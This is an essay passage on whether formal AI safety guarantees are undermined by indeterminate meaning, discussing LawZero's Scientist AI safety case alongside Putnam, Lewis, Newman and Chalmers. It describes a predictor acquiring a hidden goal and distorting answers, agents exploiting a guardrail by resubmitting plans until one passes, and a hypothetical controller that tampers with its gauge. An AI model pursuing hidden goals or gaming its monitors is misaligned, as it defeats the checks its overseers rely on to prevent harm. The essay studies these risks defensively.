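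When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Such a test could detect drift, but not an error that both systems had learned from the same human writing. The paper also proposes comparing answers to paraphrases, translations and pairs of queries that differ only in whether they concern a fact or what someone said.

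### The safety case of July 2026

The safety case that LawZero released on 2 July 2026 addresses the danger that the predictor might acquire a hidden goal and distort its answers to pursue it. Designers first choose a harmful event *H*, such as a tank bursting. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).)

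The main requirement on training is *consequence-invariance*. No part of training may reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers would have. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and engineers may not choose between versions by comparing their effects in the world. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers when asked.

The theorem in the paper is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

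If we sort randomly initialised predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the case depends on the arguments that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, a pattern that few predictors would have by chance. In his talk, Bengio compares this to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, the chance of success is 10⁻²⁰⁰. This argument doesn't cover a plant where one wrong answer could burst a tank. Bengio and colleagues expect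 *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards.

The proof would work for any event *H*, just as the proof about the tanks never mentioned the physical pressure *p*. If "a tank bursts" came to mean "somebody reports a burst tank", the bound would still hold, but it would limit the risk of reports. The design tries to deal with ambiguity by treating it as uncertainty. Suppose the predictor gives 80 per cent weight to a reading of *H* on which an action carries a 0.1 per cent risk, and 20 per cent to a reading on which the risk is 30 per cent. The combined risk is about 6 per cent, which would probably be enough to block the action. If the second reading were the intended one but had only 0.1 per cent weight, the combined risk would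 be 0.13 per cent and the action might go ahead. The protection therefore depends on the assumption that the predictor gives enough weight to the intended reading.

### Representing harm and avoiding it

A machine can have the right variable and still not use it as its owner wants. Suppose inspectors find a number inside the tank controller that tracks the physical pressure *p*₂ perfectly, even when the gauge is stuck. If training rewarded low readings, the controller might use that number to decide when to interfere with the gauge. Finding the variable would let the owner write a specification about the pressure, but it would not make the controller meet that specification.

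A language model could have the same gap. It could correctly call an attack harmful when asked and still carry it out as part of a task, because having the concept of harm doesn't determine which actions training has rewarded.

Scientist AI gives the two jobs to different components. LawZero explains that the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without having the goal of upholding it. The guardrail then decides whether to block the action, using a threshold people have chosen. The design could also serve as a guardrail for other AI agents, which do pursue goals, and Bengio says developers will have to make sure those agents don't exploit its weaknesses. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, so a concept of harm accurate enough for ordinary forecasts may not be accurate enough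 to stop the agent.

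## Does connecting symbols to the world settle their meaning or only move the question?

A reference gauge can show that *x*₂ tracks the pressure in T2, but only to a technician who already knows what pressure is. Labelled photographs can teach a network the concept "pedestrian" because the people who label them can recognise pedestrians, and Jackson's designations explain formal terms to readers who already understand English. Each method connects a symbol to the world through another word or skill whose meaning nobody has yet questioned. Supporters of the relocation view ask what makes the word "pressure" in the technician's manual stand for pressure. If the answer is a habit, a cause or another instrument, they ask the same question about it.

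### "Just more theory"

Putnam dismissed attempts to settle what words refer to as just more theory. Suppose someone proposes that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. The proposal itself contains the words "refers" and "causes". Putnam would add it to the theory and reinterpret those words along with all the others, so the enlarged theory would be as easy to make true as the old one.

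David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a statement of it true. At the plant, the constraint might be that *x*₂ stands for the quantity that drives the voltage in T2's cable. Reinterpreting "drives" and "cable" can make the statement of this constraint true even if *x*₂ stands for something in another vessel. But this interpretation still breaks the constraint, because the actual cable runs from T2.

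A challenger can ask what gives the words of this answer their meaning, and a defender who repeats the answer will seem to beg the question. Lewis thought this showed only that the rules of debate favour the challenger, even when the defender's account is true. But he did accept one lesson from Putnam, that something besides human decisions must help to fix reference. If people could settle what their words refer to just by deciding it, every constraint would be one more thing they had said, and Putnam would be right.

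Lewis's preferred candidate was *naturalness*. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, like an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few, such as the class of silver things, reflect real similarities. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* sets out the theory that grew from this idea, although scholars dispute whether Lewis held it. On this theory, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines *fit* with naturalness. An interpretation fits if it agrees with how people are disposed to use whole sentences, and it is natural if it assigns natural things to individual words. The relabelling of the tanks fits perfectly, but "at 7.5 bar or above" is a more natural property than "next in the cycle after a vessel at 7.5 bar or above", so the relabelling is incorrect on this theory.

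Sud argues that natural properties are not enough to settle meaning. Under a weak assumption about what a language can express, they leave the meaning of words like "every" and "some" radically indeterminate. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the predicates become indeterminate again. Sud's remedy is to treat some meanings of the logical words as more natural than others. This adds another constraint to the one that was supposed to settle meaning, as supporters of the relocation view would expect.

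### A rival for every constraint

In an argument from January 2026, Shamik Dasgupta grants that a relation combining fit with naturalness exists, and asks what is so special about it. The tanks can illustrate the steps of the argument.

Let *q* be a quantity that equals the pressure except in fires too hot for a gauge to survive, where it equals half the pressure. Every gauge reading of pressure ever taken was also a reading of *q*. But if such a fire drives T2 to 14 bar, *q* is 7 bar, so a proof that *q* stays at or below 8 bar would be correct but wouldn't show that the pressure does.

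According to the theory that grew from Lewis's idea, *x* refers to the pressure *p* and not to *q* because *p* is more natural. But one can also describe a rival to naturalness, a feature that *q* shares with other quantities that have odd exceptions, and a rival to reference that combines fit with this feature. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, calls these rivals *shmaturalness* and *shmeference*. So *x* refers to *p* and shmefers to *q*, and people's use of the word "pressure" helps to fix both relations. This raises the question of why anyone should judge the proof by what *x* refers to rather than by what it shmefers to.

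Saying that reference is the more natural relation doesn't settle the choice between reference and shmeference, because shmeference is the more shmatural one. The argument assumes that naturalness is what counts, which is the point at issue. Any further property used to justify choosing naturalness will have a rival that justifies choosing shmaturalness, so the regress continues.

Perhaps people simply *ought* to judge a proof by what its symbols refer to. Dasgupta claims that only an irreducible "ought" would stop the regress, one that can't be explained in terms of naturalness, use or anything else non-normative. If it could be, one could build a rival "ought" out of shmaturalness and ask why anyone should follow the original. *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (Dasgupta 2025) defends the related view that normativity is part of what objectivity is.

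Irreducible normative facts would be a lot to assume just to know what a pressure rule means. But Dasgupta also distinguishes *internal* constraints on interpretation, which come from people's actual practice, from *external* ones, which would show that practice to be right by some standard outside it. Engineers read "pressure" as *p*, correct colleagues who misread it, and would reject a proof about *q*. These constraints are internal, and the regress threatens only the attempt to justify them from outside.

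Sider thinks that an external justification is available. He holds that a rival meaning undermines the objectivity of a claim only if it could do the same job in the language, is at least as natural as the actual meaning, and would change whether the claim is true. For example, some bars sell a mixture of sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass as a martini. Whether it really is one is not an objective question, because people could have drawn the boundary of "martini" either way without changing what the word is for, and neither boundary is more natural. But if Mars contained a single atom of lithium, it would be an objective fact that there is lithium on Mars. Someone could invent a word that applies to all lithium except that atom, but its meaning would be too unnatural to matter. Shmeference is much less natural than reference, so by this test it does not undermine the objectivity of claims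 about reference.

Anyone who doubts that naturalness matters will also doubt this test. Sider accepts this and says he aims to show how a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta, whether or not Dasgupta is convinced. The argument therefore ends in something like a stalemate over external constraints.

The test is still useful to engineers because it identifies the ambiguities worth their time. Gauge pressure and absolute pressure are both ordinary quantities that can fill the same role in a specification, but "T2 is below 8 bar" can be true of one and false of the other, so the designers have to say which they mean. They also have to say whether a worker leaning over the fence counts as "near the vent". A specification written for human readers doesn't have to add that *x* isn't *q*.

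### Newman's objection

A modeller might try to avoid questions about words by claiming only that the plant and the world model share a structure. Bertrand Russell made a similar proposal about science as a whole in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman found that this would leave almost nothing to know. Lewis later credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument by half a century.

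Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, begins with Russell's definition of sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, if each of four people knows exactly two of the others, and we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of those who know each other, we get a square. The square has the same structure as the people and their acquaintance, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

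A spoon, a kettle, a rock and the Moon also have the structure of the four acquaintances under some relation. The definition Russell used counts any set of pairs as a relation, however arbitrary, and of the 64 ways to join some, all or none of the pairs among four objects, three make a square. The same is true of any four objects, so if we are told only that a collection has this structure under *some* relation, we learn only that it has four members. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is informative only if it concerns a given, definite relation, as in "Acquaintance joins these four people in a square", which could easily be false.

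Russell's defenders can say that only real relations count, not arbitrary sets of pairs, but they must then explain which relations are real. This leads back to naturalness. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* offers a similar reply by treating relations "in intension", which roughly means distinguishing them by what it is for them to hold rather than by which pairs they hold between.

The objection applies to the abstraction relation *a*, which translates the plant's physical states into the model's terms. The model passed the test for soundness even under a perverse *a* that described T2 as holding a steady 3 bar whatever its condition. If *a* describes every state as "all tanks at 3 bar", the model would still pass if we replaced the plant with any other physical system, such as a kettle.

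So the claim that *some* abstraction relation makes the model sound is nearly empty, for Newman's reason. One has to specify *a* to say anything about the plant. But unlike Newman's four objects, which came with no relations of their own, the plant has dynamics that nobody can choose. Gas flows from high pressure to low whatever anyone calls it, which gives the skeptics a basis for an argument.

### Does a rock run the tank controller?

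In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each. This threatened the theory that a mind is a kind of computation, since a rock would then have a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument and replies to it.

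Putnam's construction covers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Because outside radiation and gravity affect a rock continuously, it is never in exactly the same total state twice. To have the rock implement an automaton that alternates between A and B, we call all its states during the odd-numbered minutes A and all its states during the even-numbered minutes B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton would. With a different grouping, it would go through the states of the tank controller on a quiet afternoon.

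Chalmers objects that implementing a machine takes much more than matching one run. The transitions have to be reliable, so that a rock in state A would have moved to B even if its surroundings had been slightly different. Every rule of the automaton must also have a physical counterpart, including rules that the run never used. If one rule is that C leads to D, the rock must have some physical state that counts as C, and it must move to D whenever it is in that state. Putnam's rock meets neither condition. The abstraction relation that describes everything as 3 bar fails the second, because no physical state counts as "T2 at 7.5 bar".

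Chalmers then shows that these conditions are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it has. Let the clock's states, with the dial in one position, stand for one run of the automaton. If that run leaves some of the automaton's states unused, let another dial position stand for a run that starts in one of them, and continue until every state is used. Every claim about what would have happened is then true, because the clock would have ticked on from any starting point. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers goes on to link implementation to a richer class of automata, and implementing one of those places a very strong constraint on the physical system.

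The chemical plant's model has inputs, because the controller can open or close each valve at any moment, and a clock and dial that ignore the valves can't match its predictions about them. The model also has separate variables for separate vessels. If we require *x*₂ to depend only on the state of T2, nobody can encode it in a pattern spread across the whole site. Opening the relief valve on T2 must then lower *x*₂ and leave *x*₁ unchanged, at any pressure and in any order of commands. Few abstraction relations meet these conditions. A technician who raises the pressure in one tank at a time and watches the readings is testing a sample of them.

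Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system follows the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop is arguing against the idea that computation could explain conscious experience, and for that purpose it may be reasonable to ask why things that never happened should matter. But a safety guarantee is meant to cover runs that haven't happened, so rules that haven't been used yet still matter to the plant's owner.

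### What the causal tests leave open

Gauge pressure and absolute pressure both pass the causal tests because they rise and fall together. The quantity *q* nearly passes, since venting T2 lowers *q* even in the hottest fire. It fails only when the fire cools and *q* suddenly doubles, which breaks the rule about how fast *x* can rise. That failure may come too late to be useful.

The relabelled tanks pass every causal test because the sentence "T1 is high" is true in exactly the same physical states under either labelling. The abstraction relation is therefore also the same, so no fact about the plant's dynamics could favour one labelling over the other.

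Sud distinguishes arguments that leave open the conditions under which a whole sentence is true from arguments that leave open only what the individual words stand for. Philosophers associate the first kind with Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Kripke's example was a function called "quadding", which gives the same answers as adding for all moderately sized numbers but gives 5 for extremely large ones. Nobody has ever used the plus sign with numbers that large, so past use fits quadding as well as adding. Putnam's permutation argument is of the second kind, because it holds the truth conditions of every sentence fixed.

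A tank's safety depends on the truth conditions of whole sentences. If "*x*₂ ≤ 8" is true only in states where the steel of T2 can hold, a proof of it is worth having, whatever object the "2" picks out. But if the sentence is also true when T2 is at 14 bar in a fire, relying on the proof is dangerous. So to give an engineer reason to worry, a defender of the relocation view should argue from *q* rather than from permutations. That case is harder to prove, since no theorem of logic shows that engineers or machines are liable to mean *q*, but it is also more interesting, because a machine that meant *q* would act differently in the fire.

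### Do a language model's words refer?

Variables made of sentences, like those in Scientist AI, take their meaning from the words in them, and a language model learns its words from text alone. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that words learned this way can still refer to things in the world.

They describe a picnic at which ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, the same sentence arrives in a message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants' pattern doesn't mean anything, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. To make that claim, the message has to refer to Peano. Yet Luke may know of Peano only from an article consisting of that one false sentence, in which case he couldn't tell Peano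 from Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's words may refer too if it counts as a member of the community, even though it has no access to that history. They don't claim to settle whether it does count. They also note that a model trained on the writing of many communities could inherit much indeterminacy, as people do on a smaller scale.

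In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag objects that a word's history contains too many candidates for what the word refers to. "Water" refers to H₂O, and H₂O appears in the word's history. But so does oxygen, because every sample of water anyone has pointed to contained oxygen. The history therefore can't explain why "water" refers to the compound and not the element.

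Ostertag considers several repairs, including the idea that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists vary their use with the task. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction wants roughly the normal mixture of isotopes, while an isotope-sensitive measurement calls for something more specific. A speaker needs more than a causal link to know which use to follow. Kripke's account of how names pass from one person to another also requires each new speaker to *intend* to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Whether language models have intentions of this kind is an open question.

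This is a good concrete case for the relocation view. T2's cable has the same difficulty, since its voltage also depends on the sensor's membrane and the short pipe. The engineers settle this by saying what they want to measure, which is easy for them because they already have the concept.

However, it would do little for safety if Mandelkern and Linzen were right. If reference is as easy as it is for Luke, a monitor's word "pressure" could refer to the pressure even if the monitor only repeated the gauge reading. If the gauge stuck, the monitor's report would be false, whereas a parrot's would be meaningless, but neither report would prevent the tank from bursting.

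Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models' words refer partly through such histories and partly through internal world models, with names depending more on the histories and colour words more on the world models. One piece of evidence is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from models without giving them any translations, by matching the overall pattern of distances between words in one language to the pattern in the other. Newman's objection doesn't make this result trivial, because the distances in both languages are fixed before anyone looks for a match, and the two patterns could easily have failed to match.

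But the match is between two representations. Søgaard calls this *weak* reference and uses *strong* reference only for a link to the world itself. If a model's internal map agrees with everyone else's, it will contain the same mistakes about anything none of them has measured.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The relocation view, applied so far to *x*, cables and "water", is not limited to formal specifications. The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with the temperature of both the room and the glass, so it could be taken to represent either. A contract for valves rated to 8 bar uses words that get their meaning from other words and from the habits of a trade. If leftover indeterminacy made a proof worthless, it would also make worthless the inspector's report, the sensor manual, the minutes of the safety meeting, and every sentence in which Putnam and Dasgupta state their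 arguments.

An argument that applies equally to everything gives no reason to prefer testing to proof, or one sensor to another. Specifications could still have a special weakness, but an argument about reference in general can't reveal it. I think this is the most damaging objection to using Putnam against formal guarantees.

Bas van Fraassen's 1997 paper, also called *Putnam's Paradox*, explains why the argument loses its force when applied to a language that people are actually using. Specifying a deviant interpretation of "pressure" requires describing the wrong quantity that it assigns to the word. Anyone who can describe that quantity can also say that the interpretation is wrong, because in their own language "pressure" stands for pressure. This reply doesn't rely on natural properties, which van Fraassen thinks Lewis introduced to solve a problem that didn't exist.

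The skeptics can build on this by arguing that engineering needs only internal constraints. When a buyer and a supplier disagree about whether "8 bar" in a contract meant gauge or absolute pressure, a court can look at what they wrote to each other and what is usual in the trade. It doesn't look for a standard outside all human practice, and suppliers deliver the right valves without one. On the skeptics' view, a specification gets its meaning in the same way, because the people who write and read it share a practice that rules out *q* without anyone having to think of it.

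### A reader from outside

Van Fraassen allows one exception, which gives the relocation view its best argument. He imagines anthropologists who have only recordings of an unfamiliar language. Its speakers can settle a question about one of its words by using the word, but the anthropologists have to choose a translation, and more than one may fit however many recordings they have. This matters little for a human community, because the anthropologists could go and live with the speakers. But a network that learns from text, sensor logs and labelled images is in much the same position as someone who has only recordings.

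People who share a practice agree about more than past cases. Nearly every engineer at the plant would extend "pressure" in the same way to a fire hotter than any on record. They would assume that the gas still obeys the usual laws, and nobody had to tell them not to halve the value. A machine that learned from their records might not extend the word as they do, because *q* fits the same records. The driving networks that mistook pedestrians for red lights did something like this with a real concept, and the error did not show in their training scores.

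This rejoinder is sound, but it changes what the dispute is about. The standards of the people who wrote the rule are definite enough to make it a mistake for the machine to treat *x* as *q*. The uncertainty is about what the machine has learned. Engineers can look for such mistakes by testing unusual conditions, or by adding to the model a law that ties the pressure to the temperature of the gas, which *q* would break. Neither method requires the kind of external constraint that Dasgupta attacks with the regress argument. Both fail where people can neither state such a law nor check the answer, as with a reporter that might be giving the control room's beliefs about T2 instead of the truth.

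Some philosophers think that a machine joins the practice of using language when people start to correct it, so a chatbot trained on human feedback can refer to things even though the language model underneath it can't. Søgaard finds it awkward that, on this view, if a model was already so good that feedback left it unchanged, two identical networks would differ in whether their words refer. The two would be equally safe, since they give the same answers to the same questions. Feedback makes a machine safer only by changing the network, and whether it also makes the machine a member of the language community is a separate question.

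Deference may be more useful than membership. Putnam pointed out, in an example that Mandelkern and Linzen repeat, that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, because they use it for whatever the experts would call an elm. Engineers could similarly have a controller stop and ask when it can't tell whether an unusual condition counts as breaking the limit. This helps when the controller detects that the case is unusual and there is time to wait for an answer. A controller that has confidently learned *q* won't ask during the fire, because it won't be uncertain about whether the limit has been broken.
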